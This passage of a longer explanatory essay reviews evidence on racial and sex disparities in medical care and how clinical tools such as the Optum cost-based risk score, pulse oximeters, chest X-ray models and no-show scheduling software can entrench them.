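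Researchers also adjust for how ill patients are, which can hide a disparity if the records are incomplete. In the earlier example, doctors diagnosed 270 of 300 ill people in one group and 180 of 300 in the other. Suppose the hospital treats everyone with a diagnosis and nobody without one. An analyst who adjusts for diagnosis will report no disparity, because patients with the same recorded illness get the same treatment. Yet 90% of the ill people in the first group were treated, compared with only 60% in the second.

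Real records have gaps of this kind. Besides the missing pain scores for women, the ambulance study found that the odds of crews recording a score were 0.74 times as high for Native American patients as for white patients. An analysis limited to recorded scores leaves out patients who were never asked. Sax and colleagues had no summary score of previous illness for 18% of visits, mostly by people without Kaiser Permanente insurance, and filled in the median.

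Adjustment can also reverse the direction of a disparity. *Inequities in Opioid Administration by Race and Ethnicity for Hospitalized Patients* covers 13,058 hospital stays, in which Black patients received opioids equivalent to an average of 81 milligrams of morphine a day and white patients received 58. After adjustment, the averages were 83 for Black patients and 128 for white patients. The Black patients may have been more likely to have conditions that call for large doses, in which case the adjusted figures are the right ones. But because the adjustment reverses the result, the conclusion depends heavily on the quality of the records used to make it.

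Of these disparities, the racial gap in pain relief has the strongest evidence from real patients. It appears in very large samples, among people who reported similar pain, and for fractures, where doctors can see the cause of the pain. The gap between men and women is smaller and less consistent, but the experiment with nurses gives better evidence that staff respond to the patient's sex itself. The evidence for the triage gap for Black patients is fairly convincing because it compares patients within the same hospital. Breast cancer deaths are the most serious harm among these examples, but state death rates are the weakest evidence of how doctors treat two similar patients.

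### False beliefs about biology

Hoffman and colleagues investigated whether false beliefs about Black people's bodies lead some doctors to treat Black patients' pain differently. They asked 222 white medical students and residents (doctors in training) to judge 15 statements about biological differences between Black and white people. Eleven of the statements were false, and about half of the participants marked at least one of these as possibly, probably or definitely true. False beliefs were mostly less common among those with more training. For example, 42% of second-year students thought Black people have thicker skin, compared with 25% of residents.

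Each participant then read two medical cases, one about a Black patient and one about a white patient, and rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10. Participants who held more false beliefs than average rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the white patient's and recommended less accurate treatment for the Black patient. Those who held fewer than average rated the Black patient's pain about half a point higher and showed no racial bias in treatment. The differences in ratings nearly cancelled out, so the group as a whole did not underrate Black patients' pain.

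The experiment therefore links false beliefs to biased judgement, but it doesn't show that medical trainees in general have this bias or that the beliefs cause it. Participants who thought Black people have thicker skin may have known less medicine or differed from the others in some other way. Because everyone saw one patient of each race, some may also have guessed the study's purpose and overcorrected.

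FORRT's online record of replications lists one attempt to repeat the work in *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations*, a failed replication by Holzmeister and colleagues in 2024. That project repeated online experiments, so it probably tested Hoffman and colleagues' first study, of 92 white people without medical training, rather than their study with medical students.

*Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others' Pain* (Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz, 2012) found that white and Black Americans, including nurses, assumed that Black people feel less pain than white people. Later experiments in the paper traced this assumption to perceived status and hardship rather than race itself. Hoffman and colleagues also cite a study of real consultations in which doctors rated pain lower than the patients did for 47% of Black patients and 33.5% of other patients.

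### Money and distance

Cost keeps many people from seeing a doctor. The Commonwealth Fund found that Hispanic adults were the group most likely to go without care because of cost in 43 states in 2024. Parents also mention transport, time off work and a shortage of appointments as reasons for missing children's check-ups. But worse access does not always go with worse results. Hispanic people are less likely than white people to die early from avoidable causes, possibly because they are younger on average and smoke less. In 21 states, Black or Hispanic children had the highest vaccination rate of any group, helped by a federal programme that provides free vaccines.

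Two people in the same emergency department with the same pain score can get different drugs, and barriers to reaching a hospital can't easily explain why. Evidence from Britain, where the National Health Service treats cancer patients without charge, suggests that cost doesn't fully explain unequal care either. *Ethnic disparities in opioid prescribing for cancer pain* uses the records of 232,329 adults with cancer. In the last three months of life, Black patients received opioid prescriptions at 0.91 times the rate of white patients, and South Asian patients at 0.93 times. Both groups were more likely to have repeated hospital admissions, so they were not avoiding care. However, hospitals may have given them some opioids that the general practice records would miss.

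### Trust and the Oakland trial

Patients who distrust doctors may decline care that would help them. Alsan, Garrick and Graziani (2019), in *Does Diversity Matter for Health?*, tested whether Black men accept more preventive care from Black doctors. In 2017 and 2018 their staff recruited 1,374 men, mostly at Black barbershops in and around Oakland, California, and offered them a free health check at a clinic set up for the study. The staff also offered the men $50 for attending and free rides, but about half did not come.

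A computer randomly assigned each man to a Black or a non-Black doctor. The 14 doctors were all men, and six were Black. Each patient first saw his doctor's photograph on a tablet and chose which services he wanted from a list that included blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes tests and a flu shot. He then met the doctor, who encouraged him to accept all the services, and he could change his choices. In all, 637 men completed the study.

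Seeing the doctor's photograph made no difference to what the men chose, but after the meeting, men with a Black doctor were 18 percentage points more likely to take up a service. The effect was 20 points for the diabetes test and 26 for the cholesterol test, both of which required a blood sample. If the men had simply disliked doctors of another race, they should have chosen fewer services as soon as they saw the photograph. Alsan and colleagues think better communication explains the result, since the men talked more about their health with Black doctors. The men rated Black and non-Black doctors equally highly.

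Random assignment makes the two groups of men alike on average, so differences between them are very unlikely to explain the result. But researchers can't assign a race to a doctor, and the six Black doctors may have differed from the other eight in more than race. For example, they were more likely to see Black men regularly in their normal practice. Alsan and colleagues found that the result held when they excluded the most successful Black doctor and the least successful non-Black one. They also found that the 12 people of other backgrounds who had joined by accident were less likely to choose the blood tests and flu shot after meeting a Black doctor.

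An opinion article in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, calls the trial "fatally flawed" because it had no proper comparison group of non-Black patients. The criticism is partly right, because a comparison group of 12 is far too small to rule out that the Black doctors were simply more persuasive with everyone. Its other objections are that the men who attended were poorer and less educated than most, and that the best-known figure from the trial depends on large assumptions. That figure, an estimate that Black doctors could reduce the gap in heart disease deaths between Black and white men by 19%, assumes that men whose tests find a problem get the recommended treatment and stick to it.

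The doctors in Oakland offered only preventive care, so the trial can't show whether doctors are less likely to believe Black patients' reports of symptoms. It does show that whether a patient accepts care can depend on which doctor offers it. If a man turned down a cholesterol test, an ordinary medical record would suggest that he didn't want one, even if he would have accepted it from another doctor.

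## The case that tools entrench disparities: a score that predicted cost instead of illness

Patients cost their insurers less in a year when they turn down a cholesterol test, can't get time off work for an appointment, or have a doctor who decides that their pain doesn't call for a scan. If developers use spending to measure illness, their tool will rate these patients as healthier than they are. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found this fault in a score that health systems used across the United States, and showed that it worked against Black patients. Commercial developers rarely let outsiders see how their tools work, but these researchers had the score's inputs, its label and the patients' later health, so they could show both that the bias existed and where it came from.

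### The score and the programme

Many American hospitals and insurers run "high-risk care management" programmes for patients with several serious illnesses. Dedicated nurses coordinate these patients' care, and clinics keep extra primary care appointments open for them. Because this is expensive, health systems use a risk score to choose who gets a place. By industry estimates, these tools score roughly 200 million Americans a year. Obermeyer and colleagues did not name the company that made the tool they studied. KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) identified it as Optum, a health services company, and reported that health systems used the tool for 100 million people.

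The researchers used data from one large academic hospital on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. All were insured, 71% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65. Many patients appeared in more than one year, so the data covered about 100,000 patient-years, 11.9% of them for Black patients.

The health system automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. For other patients above the 55th percentile, it sent their primary care doctor information from their records and asked the doctor to consider enrolling them.

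The tool's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and detailed costs. Its maker had deliberately left out race. The tool was trained to predict each patient's total medical cost in the year after those claims.

Cost seemed a reasonable choice because insurers already hold the figure for every member, sicker people generally cost more, and one aim of these programmes is to save money. Optum was not unusual in choosing it. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used tools in 2016, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

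### Equal costs, unequal illness

Obermeyer and colleagues first checked whether the score was calibrated for cost. It very nearly was, so an audit that checked only cost would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, subsequent care cost an average of $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

The researchers then compared the health of patients with the same score by counting active chronic conditions, such as diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney failure. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions and white patients had 3.8, so the score, though calibrated for cost, was not calibrated for illness.

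A count of conditions reveals little about their severity, so the researchers also looked at blood pressure and laboratory results. At the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) was 5.7 points higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated from earlier trials and long-term studies that the difference in blood pressure would imply 7.6% higher mortality, and the difference in blood sugar 30%. These are extrapolations, since the researchers did not count deaths at this hospital, but they suggest that the gap in health was medically important.

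The tool flagged too few Black patients relative to their need, even though it flagged a larger share of them than of white patients. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those flagged (above the 97th percentile), which works out at about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients. But the Black patients in the sample were also considerably sicker, with an average of 1.9 active conditions compared with 1.2 for white patients.

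### Why a cost label has this effect

Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year per chronic condition on patients in group A and $1,600 on patients in group B, and a tool predicts everyone's costs perfectly. If patients qualify for extra help at a predicted cost of $8,000, a group A patient with four conditions qualifies. A group B patient with the same four conditions has a predicted cost of $6,400 and would need a fifth condition to qualify.

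More generally, if a health system spends k dollars per condition on a group, patients in that group with a predicted cost of R have R/k conditions, so a group with a lower k is sicker at every score. More accurate predictions would not close this gap, because the predictions in this example are already perfect. Leaving out race would not close it either, because the inputs include last year's bills and procedures, and group B's bills are lower.

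Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Part of this gap arose because the two groups had different illnesses. For example, Black patients more often had diabetes and high blood pressure, and white patients more often had an underactive thyroid. When the researchers held illnesses constant, the gap fell to $1,144. So a little over a third of the original gap reflected which conditions patients had, and the rest reflected lower spending on Black patients than on white patients with the same conditions.

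Comparing average spending would not have revealed this. Across the whole sample, Black patients cost more than white patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they were sicker. The health system spent less on surgery and specialist appointments for them, and more on emergency visits and dialysis for kidney failure. One would expect this pattern if Black patients were treated later in an illness, although the cost figures alone cannot prove it.

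Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two kinds of cause. Poorer patients have more trouble with transport, time off work and child care, and Black patients are more likely to be poor. Race may also affect care directly, through discrimination, distrust or poor communication, for which they cite the Oakland trial and research on how doctors judge Black patients' pain. Their data can't show how much each cause contributes, so the study is not good evidence that doctors disbelieve Black patients. But either cause would have led the tool to underrate Black patients' need, because both reduce spending on their care.

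The core of the case that tools entrench disparities is that a hospital that has spent too little on a group of patients uses the low spending as evidence that they need less, and gives the extra nurses to someone else. Patients who miss out on the programme also miss the additional appointments that would have raised their recorded costs, so they may get a low score again the next year. The study did not measure how strong that feedback is, but it showed that the first step happened without anyone intending it, in a tool that excluded race and passed a standard test of accuracy.

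### The patient swap and the change of label

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated in two ways how many more Black patients a fairer list would include, and people often confuse the results.

The first estimate came from a simulation that compared a white patient just above the threshold, the 97th percentile, with a Black patient just below it. If the Black patient had more chronic conditions, that patient took the white patient's place. The simulation repeated this until the next white patient and the next Black patient in line were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

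The 46.5% figure is the proportion of flagged patients who would be Black. The proportion of Black patients whom the tool would flag rises from about 4.5% to about 12%. The study's abstract is easy to misread because it describes the first measure as "the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help". *The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2026), a brief from the health policy research organisation KFF, similarly refers to "the share of Black patients receiving additional care".

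No actual tool could be expected to reach 46.5%, because the swaps used the conditions patients turned out to have in the year the tool was meant to predict, which nobody knows in advance. The swaps also only replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black ones, so a very ill white patient below the threshold never moved up. The figure is therefore a good measure of how unequal the two groups were at the threshold, but a poor forecast of whom a better tool would choose.

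The second estimate is closer to a forecast. The researchers trained three new tools on two thirds of the patients and tested them on the remaining third. All three used the same kind of inputs, without race, and differed only in what they were trained to predict: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. For each tool, the table describes the patients it placed at or above the 97th percentile. The middle columns give these patients' share of all the costs and conditions in the test group.

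| Label | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the prediction target from total cost to chronic conditions raised the Black share from 14.1% to 26.7%. The starting point is lower than the swap's 17.7% because it comes from the researchers' own cost tool rather than Optum's. The two results therefore shouldn't be subtracted from each other or quoted as a range.

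The switch made the tool worse at finding expensive patients. Those it ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all spending, down from 16.5%. But they accounted for 14.8% of active chronic conditions, up from 10.5%, and for almost the same share of avoidable costs as before.

According to Obermeyer and colleagues, these programmes are supposed to save money mostly by preventing the sudden crises that put people in hospital, while increasing spending on primary care and help at home. A health system concerned only with its budget would therefore do better to predict avoidable cost than total cost. Doing so would also have raised the Black share of the top group by half, to 21.0%. The usual assumption that a fairer tool must be less efficient was therefore mostly wrong here.

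### How doctors responded to the score

Doctors also helped decide who joined the programme. They could enroll patients who scored above the lower threshold, and they might have noticed that some of their Black patients were sicker than their scores suggested.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who actually enrolled with four simulated groups of the same size. The first was chosen at random to match the enrolled patients' scores, as if doctors had used only the score. The second had the same mix of scores but consisted of the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level. The last two were chosen without Optum's score, one for the highest cost and the other for the worst health, as predicted by the researchers' own tools.

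| Who joins the programme | Share who are Black | Share of all active chronic conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients who actually enrolled | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| Random patients with the same scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health at each score | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. This may overstate the correction, because by their own test the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% could easily be due to chance. The enrolled patients also had no more chronic conditions than a random group with the same scores. The claims data already contained the information needed to do better, since a tool that used it could have selected a group with almost twice as many conditions and the same mix of scores.

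The comparison is somewhat unfair to the doctors, however, because the simulated programmes enroll everyone they select. Real enrollment also depended on which clinic a patient attended, whether the patient lived in a nursing home and whether their insurance had been continuous. Although 3% of patient-years were above the automatic threshold, only 1.3% led to enrollment, so most of the people selected automatically never joined. Some may have declined, or a doctor may have had a good reason to leave them out. The data show that people did not cancel out the tool's bias at this hospital, but they don't show whether the doctors failed to notice it or were unable to act on it.

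### One hospital, missed diagnoses and unmeasured benefit

The study's most obvious weakness is that all its patients came from one academic hospital. After the researchers finished their analysis and contacted the manufacturer, the company removed much of this doubt by independently repeating the work on its national data, which covered 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. It confirmed the result, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores.

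If 12% of the national sample was Black, as at the hospital, that total comes to about a ninth of a condition per Black patient. The gap at the 97th percentile was a whole condition. The average is presumably so much smaller because most people have low scores and little illness of any kind. The bias was therefore concentrated among the very sick, who are the people the programme is for.

The published account of the replication covers only the gap in chronic conditions. The results on blood tests, alternative labels and doctors' decisions still come from one hospital, and neither dataset provides evidence about people without insurance. The hospital study concentrated on Black and white patients. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) notes that research on bias in medical AI is most thorough for Black patients and has gaps for other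 groups.

Chronic conditions are also a flawed measure of illness, because a condition appears in the records only after a doctor has diagnosed it. Black patients in the sample were sicker than white patients but had fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year against 4.9), so doctors probably had fewer chances to diagnose them. If doctors missed more of Black patients' illnesses, the true gap in health at each score was wider than 4.8 conditions to 3.8, which would strengthen the case against the cost score.

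A tool trained on recorded conditions would still miss people like the 120 undiagnosed patients in the earlier example, which weakens the case for replacing cost with conditions as the label. The change reduces label bias but doesn't eliminate it. Laboratory results measure illness more directly, but they exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. If doctors tested Black patients only when they were visibly unwell, the averages would make Black patients as a whole look sicker than they were. Blood pressure is less prone to this problem because staff measure it routinely, and it also showed a gap.

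The objection that seems hardest to answer is that being ill is different from being likely to benefit. A patient with two conditions that are getting out of control may gain much more from an extra nurse than one with six that are well controlled. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that health systems want to know who would benefit, which would require estimating what would happen to each patient with and without the programme. The industry instead assumes that the people with the greatest needs benefit most, and the study uses that assumption to judge the tool. It doesn't test whether the programme improves anyone's health.

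This objection would justify the cost score only if expensive patients benefited more than equally ill patients who cost less. The reverse seems at least as likely. Someone who already sees several specialists has less use for a nurse who arranges appointments than someone with the same diseases who keeps ending up in the emergency department. The results for avoidable cost suggest the same, and they don't depend on counting diagnoses.

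### The redesign, and what the industry did next

The researchers and the manufacturer then tried to fix the tool together. They kept its training process and its inputs, which still excluded race, but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess of chronic conditions among Black patients fell by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

Because only the label changed, this result shows that the label caused most of the measured bias. But the test slightly overstates the success, because the new index included a prediction of health and the test counted chronic conditions, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. Comparing blood pressure or blood sugar at each new score would have been a stricter test. We also can't tell from the smaller gap in the manufacturer's data how many hospitals switched to the new version, or whether any patient got better care.

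In 2019 the wider rollout was still a plan. The researchers said they were working with the company without pay and hoped to include the improvements in a future round of development. They also published their code and a synthetic version of the hospital data, which other researchers have since reanalysed. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer called on developers to run basic audits before releasing such tools. In Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms*, he later described similar results with other partners, so the repair does not seem limited to one product.

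There is less evidence that the rest of the industry followed quickly. In April 2023, in the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias*, Obermeyer said that many algorithms used for this purpose had the same bias. This may be partly because companies have little to gain from looking for faults that could embarrass them. In *Untangling AI Bias with Dr. Ziad Obermeyer* (2024), Williams and Obermeyer discussed the idea of a safe harbour where companies could talk about such problems and resolve them. In June 2026, in KFF's podcast episode *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, he discussed the industry's progress since the study.

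US law does not make it easy for regulators to catch this kind of bias. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews some medical software as if it were a physical device, but a 2016 law exempts other software. In *Lowering the Cost of Healthcare*, written testimony to a House of Representatives committee, Obermeyer (2025) called the boundary "arbitrary and confusing". A tool that reads the electrical tracing of a heartbeat needs FDA review, while one that uses laboratory results for the same purpose does not. By that logic, a score calculated from insurance claims would probably escape review too. Obermeyer also cited recent reviews which found that many FDA-authorised tools relied on small datasets from a single site and gave little information about bias.

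Federal requirements were narrowing in 2026, according to Runquist, who argues that health system leaders now have the most direct influence because they decide which tools to buy. Runquist offers them a checklist for auditing a product before purchase and sample clauses for vendor contracts.

Obermeyer wants lighter regulation and better testing. He proposed that Congress exempt all predictive algorithms from the device rules as long as they meet standards for performance and safety, and that the FDA focus on whether a tool's predictions remain accurate in new data that represent the whole population. He has a financial interest in this because he co-founded Dandelion Health, which is working with the American Heart Association to build a service that evaluates heart tools. The proposed testing would catch tools that work well at a few famous hospitals and badly elsewhere. If the maker of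 the cost score had claimed only to predict cost, the score would have passed, because it predicted cost accurately for both Black and white patients. It would have failed only if the FDA had insisted on comparing it with patients' health.

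## The case that tools entrench disparities: faulty measurements and missed diagnoses

The cost score went wrong because its makers trained it to predict spending. Predicting illness instead fixes this only if the records describe illness equally well in every group, and often they don't. A sensor can give wrong readings for some patients, and a disease that no doctor noticed is missing from the data. Even a correct prediction can harm patients if a clinic uses it badly.

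### Pulse oximeters and darker skin

A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a finger, that estimates how much oxygen the blood carries. It shines red and infrared light through the skin and compares how much of each the body absorbs (Tobin and Jubran, 2022, *Pulse oximetry, racial bias and statistical bias*). Melanin, the pigment in skin, also absorbs light. In *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, Benner, Goel and Rea (2026) link the resulting error to the light sources in commercial devices, which emit a range of wavelengths instead of one.

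Doctors can check a pulse oximeter's reading by measuring the oxygen in blood drawn from an artery. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared the two methods in hospital patients who were receiving extra oxygen. According to Physician's Weekly, the study used 10,789 pairs of readings from the University of Michigan and 37,308 from a group of other hospitals. At Michigan, when the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, which looks acceptable, the true level was below 88% in 12% of measurements in Black patients and 4% in white patients. At the other hospitals, the figures were 17% and 6%, as the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020) reported.

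*Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, a laboratory study of one manufacturer's devices, objects that Sjoding and colleagues pooled data from several manufacturers' clips, so their result may not apply to every model. The objection is fair for individual products, but the pattern has appeared in other settings. In *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, the clip missed low oxygen in 9.6% of measurements in Black children and 5.8% in white children. Doctors tend to take arterial blood from patients they are worried about, so none of these rates describes everyone who wears a clip. The studies also used recorded race as a rough substitute for skin colour.

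The error carries over into any score that uses the reading. On the National Early Warning Score, a patient whose blood oxygen is 87% should get the maximum three points. If the pulse oximeter shows 94%, she gets one. A ward that calls a doctor only when the total score reaches a threshold will call later for her than for an equally sick patient whose reading is correct.

Subtracting a fixed amount from Black patients' readings would not solve this. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) found that errors are both higher on average and more variable for Black patients. Shifting the average would leave that variation in place, so clinicians still couldn't tell which of two patients with the same reading has the larger error. The paper showed that no method of detecting low oxygen from these readings, with or without race as an input, could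 work equally well for Black and white patients.

Some evidence suggests that the error delays treatment. During the COVID-19 pandemic, guidelines recommended steroids for patients on extra oxygen, so a falsely high reading could lead doctors to withhold both, as a letter titled *A requirement for the use of supplementary oxygen* points out. *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* found that patients whose clips read too high got COVID-19 treatment later and were more likely to return to hospital. After accounting for that delay, the researchers found no significant racial difference in time to treatment. But a systematic review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, judged the evidence on clinical harm too thin and inconsistent for firm conclusions, so the effect on patients' health is much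 less well established than the difference in accuracy.

In 2013 the FDA recommended, but did not require, that manufacturers test pulse oximeters on people with a range of skin tones. According to Sleep Review, only 25% of the summaries the FDA has published for oximeters cleared since 2016 mention race, ethnicity or skin colour. The FDA's new draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), is more specific and asks for at least 150 participants in three skin-tone groups, Healthcare Dive reported. The FDA would let products that pass carry a prominent label saying so. In April 2026 the guidance was still a draft marked "not for implementation", and its recommendations are again non-binding.

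### X-ray models and illness that nobody recorded

Having experts re-read hundreds of thousands of X-rays would cost too much, so developers of image models usually use software to extract diagnoses from the radiologists' original reports. If the radiologist overlooked a disease, the software labels the image healthy.

For *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained models on 707,626 chest X-rays from three American hospitals. They measured underdiagnosis, the share of ill patients whom a model labelled healthy. In data from a Boston hospital, the only set that included race and insurance, the model more often underdiagnosed patients who were Black, Hispanic, female, young or on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. It underdiagnosed some patients who belonged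 to two of these groups even more often, such as Hispanic women compared with white women. In data from the National Institutes of Health's hospital, which admits only people whose illnesses it is studying, the model instead underdiagnosed men more often than women.

The groups with more underdiagnosis also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that random mistakes would have raised both kinds of error, so the model must have been biased towards labelling these patients healthy. They say this amplifies a bias that already exists among doctors.

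Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, reply that the study could not have detected that bias, because the labels used to test the models came from the same reports as the labels used to train them. As with the undiagnosed patients in the earlier example, a model that repeats a doctor's oversight gets credit for a correct answer. A model that spots the missed illness is charged with a false alarm, so the fairer model may look worse. Even so, the models did miss illness that radiologists had recorded, and they missed it more often in some groups.­

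Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may contain doctors' bias, and Bernhardt and colleagues say they are not defending the models as fair.

Bernhardt and colleagues also object that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used one threshold for everyone, which produces different error rates when groups differ in age or in how often they are ill. In the Stanford hospital data, 7% of white women over 40 had a clear X-ray, compared with 21% of Black women under 40. Developers can correct for differences like these by adjusting the threshold or reweighting the data. But if doctors have systematically missed disease in one group, Bernhardt and colleagues think the only effective remedy may be for experts to relabel the images.

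Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested the threshold explanation on 117 newer chest X-ray models, using data from the Boston and Stanford hospitals. Within each hospital, no model showed a statistically significant racial difference in ranking, meaning how reliably it scored X-rays with a disease above those without it. But false alarm rates differed significantly by race in 107 models at Boston and 54 at Stanford. In the typical model, the gap between the racial groups with the highest and lowest false alarm rates was 12 per 100 disease-free X-rays at Boston and 6 at Stanford.

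Fewer false alarms usually came with more missed disease. Among Boston patients under 40, the models typically raised a false alarm on 13 of every 100 disease-free X-rays from Hispanic patients and 28 of every 100 from white patients. They detected disease in 50 of every 100 affected X-rays from Hispanic patients and 70 of every 100 from white patients. One would expect this pattern if Hispanic patients' scores were lower whether or not they had disease, so fewer of them reached the shared threshold.

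The result is encouraging because a hospital can move a threshold without retraining the model. But Lotfinia and colleagues did not test that repair, and it can't recover diseases that are missing from the labels. Their samples were also too small to rule out modest differences in ranking, and racial differences in missed disease were not statistically significant within either hospital.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, avoided part of the labelling problem by using diagnoses that radiologists made specifically for testing. They studied CheXzero, a model that learns by matching X-rays to the text of their reports. For the conditions they highlight, CheXzero was at least as accurate as three radiologists on 666 Stanford X-rays, but its gaps between groups in missed disease were larger than the radiologists'.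 This is direct evidence that a model can miss disease more unequally than the doctors it might assist. However, the racial comparison probably rests on few people. Black patients make up about 5% of the full Stanford collection, which would be only 36 of the 666 images if the test set had the same mix.

### Medical notes as training data

Ordinary medical notes contain the doctor's view of the patient, while radiology reports mostly describe images. If doctors order fewer tests for patients they call "poor historians", those patients will have fewer recorded diagnoses. A model trained to predict diagnoses from notes could then learn to associate "poor historian" with good health, and give low risk scores to later patients described that way.

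Omissions from medical records could also entrench disparities, even when the notes contain no loaded language. In the study of emergency departments, nurses were less likely to record women's pain scores than men's, and a model cannot take unrecorded pain into account.

Some researchers have tested whether models pick up such differences. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Hurtful Words*, trained a language model on hospital notes and used it for more than 50 prediction tasks. When its accuracy differed by patients' sex, language, ethnicity or insurance, it was often higher for the majority group. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, removed explicit mentions of race from notes and found that software could still identify patients' race, although human experts could not. In a simulation, models trained on these edited notes still reproduced biased treatment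 decisions.

Lotfinia and colleagues also removed words for race and sex, along with ages, from X-ray reports before training their models. The racial gap in false alarms remained significant in 25 of 26 models, so deleting demographic words does little to fix it.

None of these experiments isolated the effect of words that express doubt about the patient. A direct test would delete only phrases such as "claims" and "poor historian", leave the symptoms and test results in place, and see whether the model's predictions changed. Without such a test, the idea that models learn doctors' disbelief is plausible but unproven.

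### Accurate predictions and double-booked appointments

Clinics lose money when patients miss appointments, so some use software to predict who will not come and double-book their slots. In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2022) studied how this affects waiting times at a large specialty clinic where Black patients missed more appointments than other patients.

Suppose a clinic books two patients into the same 20-minute slot and each has a 40% chance of not coming. A patient who arrives has a 60% chance of finding the other one there, and in half of those cases has to go second. The average wait is 0.6 × 0.5 × 20, or 6 minutes. If each patient had only a 10% chance of missing the appointment, the average wait would be 9 minutes. The clinic therefore keeps total waiting down by double-booking the people most likely to be absent, but those who do come may have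 to wait while the other patient is seen.

Samorani and colleagues found that standard scheduling based on predicted no-shows made Black patients wait about 30% longer than others. This can happen even when the predictions are accurate. Someone who misses appointments because the bus is unreliable gets a worse appointment, and so does a punctual patient whom the software classes as similar. A clinic could instead use the same prediction to offer a lift or a reminder call.

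The researchers also changed the scheduling software to minimise the racial gap in waiting as well as the clinic's costs. This removed the gap with no significant increase in cost. Their results come from simulated schedules, some based on the clinic's real data, so they don't show how patients would respond.

### Feedback loops

Long waits may discourage patients from coming back, which would raise their predicted risk of missing the next appointment. This would be a feedback loop, in which a tool's output changes the data it later uses.

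A feedback loop can preserve a gap or widen it, depending on how people act on the predictions. For example, two equally ill groups might have had 60 and 40 recorded diagnoses last year because doctors scanned more people in the first group. A clinic has 100 scans available this year, and half of all scans find disease. If it divides the scans in proportion to last year's diagnoses, it will find 30 cases in the first group and 20 in the second, and the ratio will stay at 60 to 40 every year. If it instead gives every scan to the group with the higher predicted rate, the second group will have no recorded diagnoses this year.

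Retraining can create such a loop, but the cost score could produce one even if its developer never updated it, because its inputs included the previous year's bills.

Researchers have mostly studied feedback loops in medicine through simulation. Vaid and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, simulated what happens when hospitals act on predictions about intensive care patients and then retrain the models on the results. The models became less accurate. If doctors successfully treat the patients a tool flags, the new records make the warning signs look harmless. This loop begins with good care and doesn't necessarily affect one group more than another. Nobody appears to have followed a clinical tool in use through a complete loop and shown that it widened a disparity, so this part of the case against tools remains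 a reasonable prediction.

### The structural critique and the reply

Some critics think that listing faults one by one misses the larger problem. The sociologist Ruha Benjamin (2019) made this argument in *Assessing risk, automating racism*, a commentary published alongside the study of the cost score. The history behind medical data includes segregated hospitals, racist medical teaching and unequal insurance. Developers who ignore that history can reproduce its effects without ill will, and Benjamin thinks this indifference may do more damage than malice. She also objected to the usual description of the cost score, arguing that it is misleading to say that Black patients cost less when the health system values them less, or to blame their lack of trust when medical institutions have not been trustworthy.

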